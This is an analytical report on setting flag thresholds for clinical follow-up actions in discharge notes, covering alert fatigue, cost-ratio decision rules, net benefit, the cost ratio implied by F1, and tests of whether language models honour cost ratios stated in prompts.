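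A doctor who overrides an alert may still plan to follow up. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again.

### Effective recall

A correct flag that nobody acts on is as useless to the patient as a miss. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* makes this point about hospital alarms that never get a clinician's attention. Effective recall takes it into account:

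effective recall = recall × share of true flags that staff act on

Suppose one system has 95% recall but raises so many false flags that staff act on only half of its true ones. Its effective recall is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 48%. A stricter system with 75% recall, whose true flags staff act on 80% of the time, has an effective recall of 60%, so patients get more of their follow-up with it despite its lower recall. To match that, staff would need to act on about 63% of the first system's true flags.

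Precision can therefore affect patients even if no false flag leads to an order. It could also change which model is better for laboratory tests, where GPT-5.2 has 74% recall and Gemini 66%. GPT-5.2 is better unless staff act on its true flags at less than 89% (66 / 74) of the rate at which they act on Gemini's.

Probability matching, the theory that people respond to a signal about as often as they expect it to be right, predicts a bigger drop. If staff acted on 73% of GPT-5.2's true flags and 89% of Gemini's, in line with each model's precision, effective recall would be 54% for GPT-5.2 and 59% for Gemini. For medication, Claude would still be far ahead of GPT-5.2, at 32% against 16%, because it has both higher precision and higher recall. Effective recall may therefore be highest at an intermediate threshold, much as Wu and colleagues found that models with intermediate restraint were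 the safest.

But reducing false flags does not always raise effective recall. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared three kinds of alarm for 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. An alarm counted as useful if it related to a change in the patient's treatment. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of alarm | Alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | Precision | Useful alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
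| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limits on vital signs | 132 | 7% | 9.6 |
| Early-warning score | 5 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 18% | 5.8 |

The early-warning score had the highest precision but gave only about an eighth as many useful alarms as the fixed limits. Staff could ignore seven out of eight useful alarms from the fixed limits and still respond to about as many as the score gave. The machine-learning alarms are a better compromise, giving 60% as many useful alarms as the fixed limits with a quarter as many alarms in total. Several alarms may concern the same event, so the gap in events detected could be smaller.

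Effective recall also includes actions that staff would have carried out without the flag. Penda could estimate how many because its software also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have the tool, recording the alerts it would have shown them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer problems uncorrected than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so false flags were not the main reason the difference was small. Coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues substantially reduced the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved.

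### Is the problem precision or the number of flags?

A hospital needs to know whether the number of flags or their low precision makes staff respond less. If staff can handle only so many flags, cutting any of them helps, and a rare category can have low precision without doing much harm. If staff react to low precision, they will learn to ignore even a rare flag that is usually wrong. MedGemma, for example, raises fewer than one imaging flag per note, but four out of five are false.

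Some of the best evidence on volume comes from Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is roughly what would happen if clinicians had time for a fixed number of reminders. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders acts on 0.6 per visit, and one who accepts 14% of four acts on 0.56. Clinicians with more reminders were therefore acting on about the same number in total, rather than giving up on reminders. The study compared different clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

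The same study offers less evidence about precision. There were over a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the clinician had already seen it for the same patient within a year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. But a repeated reminder may be correct, since the patient may still need the vaccine.

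Response to alerts does not always fade with time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that response peaked early and then declined for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. They also cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

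Other studies of alert volume disagree. Ray and colleagues describe its relationship with acceptance as inconsistent and nonlinear. Only one of their 22 reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, as the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, which a test of the precision theory would need. Removing irrelevant alerts doesn't separate the effects of volume and precision either, because it reduces one and raises the other. When one hospital removed such alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

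Experiments, mostly on driving or industrial tasks, can separate the two by changing only how often a warning is right. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which frequent false alarms made people slower and less likely to respond, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes conflicting results from driving simulators. More false alarms reduced drivers' compliance in some studies but changed it little in others. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

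Two studies of clinical alerts suggest that low precision is at most part of the reason doctors don't act on them. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, researchers checked patients' records and confirmed the diagnosis the alert was meant for in about 54% of them. Doctors took action after only 11% of alerts. If about 54% of all alerts were correct, doctors acted on at most about a fifth of the correct ones, far below what probability matching predicts. The alert had no effect on patients' headaches.

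*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a much better response to alerts that appeared when a doctor prescribed a common type of painkiller to a patient whose genes slow its breakdown. Doctors accepted 63% of these alerts, and the rate barely changed between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96% if the patient had not taken such a drug before but only 40% if the patient had, perhaps because earlier use without trouble made the warning seem unnecessary. Emergency doctors accepted 96%, while family and internal medicine doctors accepted 48%.

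A laboratory follow-up flag could also be welcomed or dismissed depending on when it appears, even at the same precision. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appear when a patient's chart is opened, because the clinician has opened it for another purpose. The clinician would have welcomed a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

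Low precision probably reduces response, but there is no good estimate of how much for follow-up flags. A hospital would have to measure the effect by sampling flags that reviewers have confirmed as correct and checking how many led to action. Ray and colleagues recommend testing for alert fatigue in a similar way, by looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

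### When staff stop looking

Staff who trust a system, by contrast, act on its flags but may stop looking for the actions it missed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research showing that people monitor a system less well when it is highly reliable. In one of the studies it describes, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand.

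At 67% recall, Claude misses about one medication action per CLIP note, so anyone who reads the notes will soon find that its list is incomplete. A system with 95% recall would miss about one action in every seven notes. A reader could check several notes in full, find nothing missing, and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

The design also affects how likely people are to read the unflagged sentences. Highlighting draws a doctor's attention away from them but leaves them on the screen, while someone working through a list of tasks may never open the note.

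If nobody reads the notes, effective recall is the share of follow-up that patients get. The English practices left 7.3% of medication changes undone without such software, so matching them would require an effective recall of about 93%. A system with 95% recall would reach that only if staff acted on at least 98% of its true flags. No model in the CLIP comparison could reach it for medication, even if staff acted on every flag.

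## How should the costs of the two errors set a threshold for each category?

A system should flag a sentence when the expected harm of missing a follow-up action there is at least as great as the expected harm of a false flag. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false flag, the system should flag sentences with at least about a 17% probability of containing an action. Medication, imaging and laboratory actions need different thresholds if their ratios of harm differ, but there is little evidence on those ratios. Tuning each category for F1 also produces different thresholds, but it allows more false flags in the categories that are hardest to recognise, whether or not a miss there is dangerous. Where a note shows how serious it would be to miss an action, that severity is a better basis for the threshold than the category.

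### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a system estimates that a sentence has probability p of containing a real follow-up action. Write C_FP for the cost of a false flag and C_FN for the cost of a miss. If the system flags the sentence, the flag is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the sentence unflagged, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

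(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

| Cost ratio (miss : false flag) | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the sentences given a 20% probability contain an action.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace the rule to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer about when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer's better-known article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats without a test above the upper one, and tests in between.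 A hospital could similarly ignore the lowest-scoring sentences, highlight the middle group for someone to check, and prepare an order only for the highest-scoring.

The same rule reached machine learning through Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan showed that the four possible outcomes each have a cost, but the decision depends on only one number derived from those costs. He also warned against measuring the four costs from different baselines. In his example, a widely used German loan dataset, the cost table assigns a bank a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, so the two costs should be equal. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted the time staff spend reading false flags but not the time they spend reading true ones.

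Few hospitals could readily state their cost ratio. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability p instead, since acting is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is at least (1 − p) / p. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her is at least about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't. For a sentence with a 10% chance of containing a follow-up action, a doctor would ask whether missing the action is at least nine times as bad as reading a false flag.

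Nixon and colleagues also estimated the cost ratios behind doctors' judgements in an earlier survey, in which 553 practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of several diseases. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the practitioners were partly reporting how willing they would be to act. If so, their answers imply cost ratios of about 16 for pneumonia, 17 for breast cancer and 21 for coronary artery disease, or thresholds of 4–6%. This explanation is only a hypothesis, although older research on chest X-rays gives a similar ratio of about 15 for pneumonia. The ratios are also for missed diseases, and a missed flag is usually less serious because someone else may notice the request.

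For follow-up actions, the harm rates from the English records can be roughly converted into staff time. The records suggested about one harm for every 96 missed medication flags and one for every 19 missed test flags. If each false flag takes two minutes to dismiss, a hospital using a cost ratio of 10 accepts up to 20 minutes of dismissing false flags for each extra action found. For medication, that is up to 32 hours of work to prevent one harm, which in these records often meant several days in hospital, compared with about six hours for tests.

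A hospital willing to spend 32 hours in both cases would use cost ratios of 10 for medication and about 50 for tests, which give thresholds of 9% and 2%. This is the simplest argument for separate thresholds, but the fivefold difference in harm rates could easily be due to chance. The calculation also leaves out spurious orders, and including them would raise both thresholds.

### The last flag and the average flag

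The threshold sets the minimum probability that each flag is correct, not the average precision. Suppose a system flags five sentences, and the flags have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 20% of being correct. On average, 56% of such flags are correct, but the decision to include the last one depends on its own 20% probability.

Confusing average precision with the threshold can lead to a badly wrong setting. In the earlier 1,000-sentence example, System A's threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a cost ratio of 9, meaning that a miss is treated as nine times as bad as a false flag. Because average precision at that threshold is 50%, a hospital might wrongly conclude that the two errors are treated as equally bad. A hospital with a cost ratio of 5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 17%, might make the opposite mistake and keep adding flags until average precision fell to 17%. Most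 of the recently added flags would then have much less than a 17% chance of being correct.

Staff can check a threshold by taking a random sample of flags that scored just above it and counting how many are correct. If the threshold is 17% and only 5% of these flags are correct, the threshold is too low or the model's probabilities are too high. This check takes less work than measuring recall, which requires reading unflagged sentences too.

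### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a system does at a given cost ratio. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced it for comparing medical prediction models. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the formula, in which n is the number of cases and t is the threshold:

net benefit = true flags / n − (false flags / n) × t / (1 − t)

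The factor t / (1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a cost ratio of 5, each false flag cancels a fifth of a true flag. The table gives the net benefit of Systems A and B calculated this way, in true flags per 1,000 sentences.

| System and threshold | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 0.5 | 50 | 58 | 59 |
| A at 0.3 | 40 | 72 | 76 |
| A at 0.1 | 0 | 72 | 81 |
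| B at 0.3 | 60 | 84 | 87 |
| Flag every sentence | −800 | −80 | 10 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best of System A's three thresholds falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the cost ratio rises. System B is best in every column, so a hospital could choose between the two systems at these settings without first agreeing on a cost ratio.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recommends comparing any model with the two extremes of treating everyone and treating no one. For discharge notes, treating everyone means flagging every sentence, so the doctor reads the whole note. This is better than using System A at 0.1 if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false flag, because the 820 sentences System A leaves unflagged contain 10 real actions and 810 non-actions. A miss could well be that much worse if a false flag wastes only the few seconds it takes to read a sentence.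 In that case, the doctor should read the whole note, whatever the system flags.

A system has a positive net benefit, meaning it is better than flagging nothing, only if the cost ratio is above (1 − precision) / precision. For Claude Sonnet 3.5's medication flags on the CLIP notes, a miss must be at least 1.1 times as bad as a false flag. For MedGemma-27B's imaging flags, a miss must be at least 3.9 times as bad.

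*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an area under the curve (a standard measure of ranking) of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from either fact alone, but net benefit reflects both.

### The cost ratio hidden in F1

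Most developers tune for F1 instead, which also implies a cost ratio between the two errors. F1 equals 2 × correct flags / (real actions + flags). Adding one flag with probability p of being correct raises the top of the fraction by 2p on average and the bottom by 1, so F1 rises on average only if p is greater than half the current F1.

A developer who wants the highest F1 should accordingly keep adding flags until p falls to half the F1 score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for calibrated probabilities:

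best threshold for F1 = highest achievable F1 / 2

Setting this equal to 1 / (1 + cost ratio) gives the cost ratio that the developer has adopted, knowingly or not:

implied cost ratio = (2 − F1) / F1

F1 is usually described as counting a miss and a false flag equally, and the two errors do have equal weight in its denominator. But finding an action also adds to the numerator, so the implied ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false flag is 1 only if F1 is perfect, and otherwise it is higher.

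The next table applies the formula to the scores Mullenbach and colleagues published for their better BERT classifier. The thresholds are approximate because they rest on the assumptions that the probabilities are calibrated and that the test scores are the highest achievable.

| Category | F1 | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | 0.887 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Patient instructions | 0.841 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
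| Laboratory | 0.745 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Medication | 0.668 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Imaging | 0.566 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Procedures | 0.548 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Other | 0.365 | 0.18 | 4.5 |

Tuning for F1 gives misses the most weight relative to false flags in "other", a mixed category that includes faxing results to another clinic and monitoring a patient's diet. A miss there counts as 4.5 times as bad as a false flag, while a missed medication change counts as only twice as bad. Doctors would be unlikely to choose these priorities, which arise because "other" is the hardest category to recognise and so has the lowest F1.

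The implied ratio also changes when the model improves. Mullenbach and colleagues' simplest model, which uses only the words a sentence contains, had an F1 of 0.343 for imaging, implying a ratio of 4.8. With BERT, the ratio fell to 2.5. A missed scan is just as dangerous with the better model, but tuning for F1 gives it about half as much weight.

Maximising F1 sets an especially bad threshold when a model can't recognise a category at all. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model gives every case the same probability, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. For imaging on the 100 CLIP test notes, that would mean flagging all 15,591 sentences to find about 28 actions, for an F1 of only 0.004. A macro F1 can hide this problem because it averages the category with others where the model does well.

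The language models that Dalmia and colleagues tested had no adjustable threshold, but F1 still influenced their operating points. The researchers chose the prompts and the number of sentences per batch by macro F1. To protect clinically sensitive categories such as medication, they also rejected any setting that lowered a category's F1 by more than a tolerance of 5–10%. This rule doesn't distinguish a loss of recall from a loss of precision. Claude has 67% recall and 48% precision for medication. A prompt that swapped the two figures would have had the same F1 and passed, although it would miss 19 more of every 100 medication actions.

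A common alternative is F-beta, which gives recall more weight when β is above 1:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Tuning for F2 (F-beta with β = 2) favours recall, but it has the same flaw as F1. The best threshold is the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β², so the implied cost ratio for F2 is (5 − F2) / F2. This ratio is 4.6 for an easy category with an F2 of 0.9, and 9 for a hard one with an F2 of 0.5.

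Other formulas have similar problems. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes a score equal to half the product of precision and recall. The best threshold for this score is half the precision, so it also depends on how well the system performs. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) argue that every metric penalises errors differently, so developers should choose one that matches the cost of errors in practice.

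The problem in CLIP would be easy to fix. When Mullenbach and colleagues searched for each category's threshold, they could have kept the one with the highest net benefit at a chosen cost ratio instead of the highest F1. The search doesn't need calibrated probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a model only has to rank cases correctly by probability to reach the best F-beta, and the same is true of net benefit.

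### When staff time is limited

Every flag takes time to review, whether it is true or false. The cost of this time depends on what else staff could be doing. A version of the threshold rule that includes it uses three quantities:

- w, the harm averted if staff act on a real action
- m, the minutes it takes to review a flag
- v, the value of a minute of staff time, in the same units as w

The flag is worth reviewing if the expected harm averted is at least the value of the time:

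p × w ≥ v × m, or p ≥ v × m / w

The table uses invented values, with v = 1.

| Category | Harm averted (w) | Review minutes (m) | Threshold | Equivalent cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Imaging | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Laboratory | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |

Medication and laboratory actions have the same threshold here because a missed medication change does twice as much harm as a missed blood test, but a medication flag also takes twice as long to review. A missed scan does four times as much harm as a missed blood test, but the imaging threshold is only slightly lower than the laboratory one. A hospital that considered only harm would set the wrong thresholds for the three categories relative to each other.

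This is the earlier rule with the costs measured from a single baseline, as Elkan advised. A false flag costs v × m. A miss costs w − v × m, because it also saves the time needed to review the action. For medication, the cost ratio is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4, so the threshold is again 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

When staff can't review every flag, they should start with those whose review averts the most expected harm per minute, p × w / m. Suppose a pharmacist has three minutes left, and w and m have the values in the table. The imaging flag has a 30% chance of being real, the medication flag 50% and the laboratory flag 60%. Reviewing the imaging flag averts more expected harm than reviewing either of the others, at 6 units, but takes all three minutes. Reviewing both the medication and laboratory flags takes the same time and averts 5 + 3 = 8 units.

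The value of a minute, v, then equals the value per minute of reviewing the last flag. On a busy day v might double, which would double all three thresholds, to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. A fixed threshold is therefore a compromise between quiet and busy days, and a list sorted by expected harm averted per minute would adapt better.

False flags that lead to spurious orders cost more than reading time. If s is the average extra harm per false flag, the threshold becomes

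p ≥ (v × m + s) / (w + s)

Suppose a spurious drug change does 5 units of harm. The next table combines this figure with the invented approval rates from the earlier comparison of designs.

| Design | False flags that lead to a drug change | Average extra harm (s) | Medication threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlight | 2% | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Worklist | 10% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Prepared order | 30% | 1.5 | 0.30 |
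| Automatic order, no review | 100% | 5 | 0.33 |

With these numbers, the threshold depends more on the design than on the category. A hospital that moved from highlights to prepared orders without raising its thresholds would accept too many false flags, even if those thresholds had been right for highlights.

### How much do separate thresholds gain?

Separate thresholds should help most when the categories' cost ratios differ widely. For example, suppose medication has a cost ratio of 10 and laboratory tests a cost ratio of 1, and System A performs equally well on both, with 100 real actions in each category. The table gives the benefit in units of one false flag, so finding a medication action is worth 10 and a laboratory action 1.

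| Setting | Medication | Laboratory | Total benefit | Total flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 0.5 for both | 590 | 50 | 640 | 140 |
| A at 0.3 for both | 760 | 40 | 800 | 240 |
| A at 0.1 for both | 810 | 0 | 810 | 360 |
| A at 0.1 for medication, 0.5 for laboratory | 810 | 50 | 860 | 250 |
| B at 0.3 for both | 870 | 60 | 930 | 240 |

Even with a tenfold difference in cost ratios, separate thresholds raise the total benefit by only 6% over the best shared threshold. Replacing System A with System B raises it by 15% without category thresholds. A hospital with a mediocre system should therefore look for a better one before spending much time on thresholds.

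The 6% understates the gain in one respect, though, because it doesn't account for how staff respond to fewer flags. Separate thresholds reduce the number of flags from 360 to 250, and staff who see fewer flags may act on more of them. But laboratory recall also falls from 90% to 60%, which is acceptable only if a missed blood test is no worse than a false flag.

If the cost ratios are closer together, a shared threshold is almost as good. In the staff-time example, the category thresholds were 0.15 and 0.20. Using 0.20 for every category would miss only the imaging sentences with probabilities between the two. Checking a sentence with a 17% probability of containing an action is worth 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 units on average and takes 3 units of time, so missing it loses just 0.4 units.

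### Severity differs within a category

The medication category includes both stopping a blood thinner and finishing a course of antibiotics, so a single threshold will be wrong for many actions. Elkan makes the same point about credit card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. With the other costs in his example, a bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

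The same can be true of medication. Suppose one medication action in ten averts 55 units of harm and the rest avert 5 each. The average is 10, so with two minutes of review the category threshold is still 0.20. But the right threshold is about 0.04 for the serious actions and 0.40 for the others. The category threshold would leave many serious actions unflagged and flag minor ones that aren't worth the review time.

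A hospital could set thresholds by severity instead, as in the table below. The examples and cost ratios are invented.

| If nobody acts | Example | Cost ratio | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm within days | Adjust the antibiotic when the culture result arrives | 20 | 5% |
| Serious harm within months | Repeat the chest CT for a growing nodule | 10 | 9% |
| Symptoms or an extra visit | Start a laxative with the new painkiller | 5 | 17% |
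| Probably no harm | Recheck a slightly low vitamin D | 1 | 50% |

Severity is hard to know. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes Elkan's work with Zadrozny on problems where neither the cost nor the probability of a new case is known in advance, so the software has to estimate both. A language model could estimate severity from the drug or test named in a sentence, but it would sometimes be wrong. Doctors may misjudge it too, since many would probably put laxatives in the bottom group despite the readmissions in the English records.

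When the text gives no clue to severity, the expected harm averted is p multiplied by the average harm for the category, so the category threshold is the best available. A practical approach would be to start with category thresholds and lower them for a short list of actions that local records show to be harmful when missed.

The calculation must count severity only once. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn about double counting in treatment decisions, where a bad outcome can be part of both the definition of the disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. The same error could occur with follow-up flags if a developer asks the model how important a sentence is and uses the answer as p. Dangerous actions would already have higher scores, so lowering their threshold would count the danger again. The developer should ask only whether the sentence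 contains an action.

### Sentences with several labels and categories with few cases

In the CLIP training notes, 28.6% of labelled sentences belong to more than one category, so category thresholds can give conflicting answers about the same sentence. The simple solution is to flag the sentence if it passes any of its thresholds, but this can miss sentences that narrowly fail several. Take a sentence with a 15% chance of being a medication action and an 18% chance of being a laboratory action, as might happen with the warfarin sentence. Both are below the thresholds of 0.20 in the staff-time example. But a doctor who reads the sentence checks for both at once, so the two expected benefits should be added together:

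0.15 × 10 + 0.18 × 5 = 2.4

If the review takes two minutes and one person sees the whole sentence, the sentence is worth flagging. If medication flags go to a pharmacist and laboratory flags to a nurse, each has to spend time on the sentence, and separate thresholds are correct. The 28.6% overlap is probably less of a problem for medication, imaging and laboratory actions than it appears, since many of the double labels must come from the software rule that marked everything under certain headings as a patient instruction.

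Rare categories may have too few cases to tune a threshold on. The 100 CLIP validation notes should contain about 28 imaging sentences and only about 8 in "other". A threshold that suits those few sentences may not suit other notes. Mullenbach and colleagues' results show signs of this instability. Across training runs, the better BERT classifier's macro F1 had a standard deviation of 0.028, about three times that of its micro F1, which pools all the labels and so depends mostly on common categories.

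A well-chosen threshold can still help with a rare category. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several classifiers on an artificial dataset of 100,000 examples in which one class was rare, and tuning the threshold raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%. But nobody has that many examples for imaging follow-up.

The cost-based rule needs less data because the threshold comes from the cost ratio rather than a search. The hospital only has to check that the probabilities are accurate near the threshold. Reviewers would need to read about 200 sentences scored near 0.15 to confirm, to within 5 percentage points, that about 15% of such sentences are real imaging actions. Most would not be real actions, so 200 borderline sentences should be far easier to collect than 200 imaging actions. If 200 is still too many, the hospital can check calibration for imaging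 and procedures together, though the result may not be accurate for either one alone.

### Choosing another model is not the same as moving a threshold

Dalmia and colleagues recommend "category-specific model selection or threshold tuning", but the two aren't interchangeable. A better model can improve precision and recall together, which moving a threshold normally can't. But choosing among models with fixed settings doesn't let a hospital apply the ratio of error costs it wants.

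For laboratory tests, GPT-5.2 is the best of the five models at any cost ratio above about 2.4. If they only chose between models, a hospital with a cost ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of 20 would both use GPT-5.2 at the same setting, although the second should accept many more false flags. Using a different model for each category also means testing and updating several models. It is better to choose the best model for the category first, then adjust its threshold if it has one.

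### Hospitals with different values or different patients

Two hospitals can reasonably use different cost ratios. A missed flag rarely matters where pharmacists read every discharge summary anyway, but it matters more where staff rely on the list of flags. Doctors and patients also differ in how they weigh the errors. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the threshold rule, doubling the weight given to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold.

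A hospital can learn its staff's values by asking them about specific cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* asks clinicians to weigh harms and benefits intuitively, as they already do when they treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. For follow-up, staff could compare one forgotten potassium check with 5, 10 or 20 false flags. Their answers will vary, but an exact figure isn't always necessary. For medication, Claude is better than GPT-5.2 at any cost ratio above about two-thirds, so staff who disagree about whether the ratio is 3 or 30 would still choose the same model.

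Differences between patients require another adjustment. If follow-up actions are more common at a second hospital, the probabilities should rise but the threshold should stay the same. Elkan's formula for this amounts to multiplying the odds that a sentence contains an action by the ratio of the second hospital's overall odds to the first's. Suppose a system was calibrated at a hospital where 2% of sentences contain a medication action, and the figure at the second hospital is 5%. A sentence with a probability of 10% at the first hospital should have a probability of about 22% at the second. At a cost ratio of 5, only the second hospital should flag it.

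The formula works only if actions and non-actions look the same in both hospitals' notes and differ only in frequency. That won't be true of Boston and England, where even the definition of a medication action is different, so an English practice would need to recalibrate the system on its own summaries.

Suppliers should therefore let each hospital set its own cost ratio, because a fixed threshold imposes the supplier's choice on every hospital. Stating the ratio in the prompt may not be enough. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with explicit cost ratios and found that the models did not reliably adjust their decisions to match.

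## Can a language model be held to a chosen threshold?

A language model can be held to a chosen threshold only approximately, and more reliably by setting the threshold outside the model than by describing it in the prompt. Recent models usually flag more when a prompt describes misses as more serious, but some respond too weakly, and older models often respond to the size of the number whether it describes misses or false alarms. The most dependable method is to have the model give each sentence a probability and then choose the cut-off using notes that local staff have reviewed. Researchers have tested prompts that state relative weights for the two errors in emergency triage and diabetes risk, but apparently not in follow-up actions.

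### The cost ratio behind a yes or no

A yes-or-no prompt about whether a sentence is actionable doesn't specify the confidence required for a yes. The model's answers still imply a threshold, and therefore a relative weight for missed follow-ups and false alarms, that nobody chose.

These defaults can be extreme. Without mentioning the consequences of errors, Liu and colleagues asked four models to sort women into high or low risk of diabetes. The models gave a high-risk label to 88–98% of the women who had the condition or later developed it, but also to 51–72% of the others.

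Defaults also differ by type of model. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 5,074 artificial incident reports and asked them whether Minnesota law would require a hospital to report each event. The models' scores imply that about 30% of the events were reportable. The last column of the table is calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | False flags per 100 reportable events |
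| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed, large | 91% | 97% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, large | 86% | 99% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open, large | 74% | 93% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open, large | 64% | 82% | 47 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Small | 44% | 96% | 122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Small | 49% | 75% | 78 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 38% | 96% | 159 |

MedGemma's recall is almost the same as Gemini's, but it raises about 17 times as many false flags. Its precision is only a little better than the 30% that would result from reporting every event. The two models differ most clearly in 257 cases where the law is ambiguous and the right answer is to refer the case to a person. MedGemma called 98% of these reportable, and Gemini called 24% reportable.

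A model's tendency to over-report or under-report on one task does not reliably predict its tendency on another. MedGemma over-reports incidents, yet it missed two-thirds of the medication actions in the CLIP notes.

The most widely discussed case of a bad default is ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it recognised only 48% of emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same written cases. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 recognised 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

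These false-alarm rates are shares of the 512 non-emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught about 31 of the 64 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms, so its precision was roughly 38%. The other models' precision was somewhere between 30% and 51%.

Yamin and colleagues argue that the service's problem was mostly how it implicitly weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, rather than a lack of medical knowledge. They asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. All of them ranked the patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95–99% of the time.

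The cost ratio can't be the whole explanation. With the best cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities, the service would have caught more than 48% of emergencies at the same false-alarm rate, so its decisions must also have been inconsistent. The researchers could not rerun the service itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions. The 64 emergencies also probably represent only four different medical situations, because each case comes in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex.

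### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues tried seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. In one prompt, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost.

Researchers checked whether a model complied with a chosen threshold by comparing its decisions with the probabilities it had given in separate conversations. If a model sends patients to hospital whenever its own probability is above about 9%, its decisions imply a cost ratio of 10. The researchers tested six models on 1,248 versions of the cases, with each model at three levels of reasoning (how much intermediate working it does before answering).

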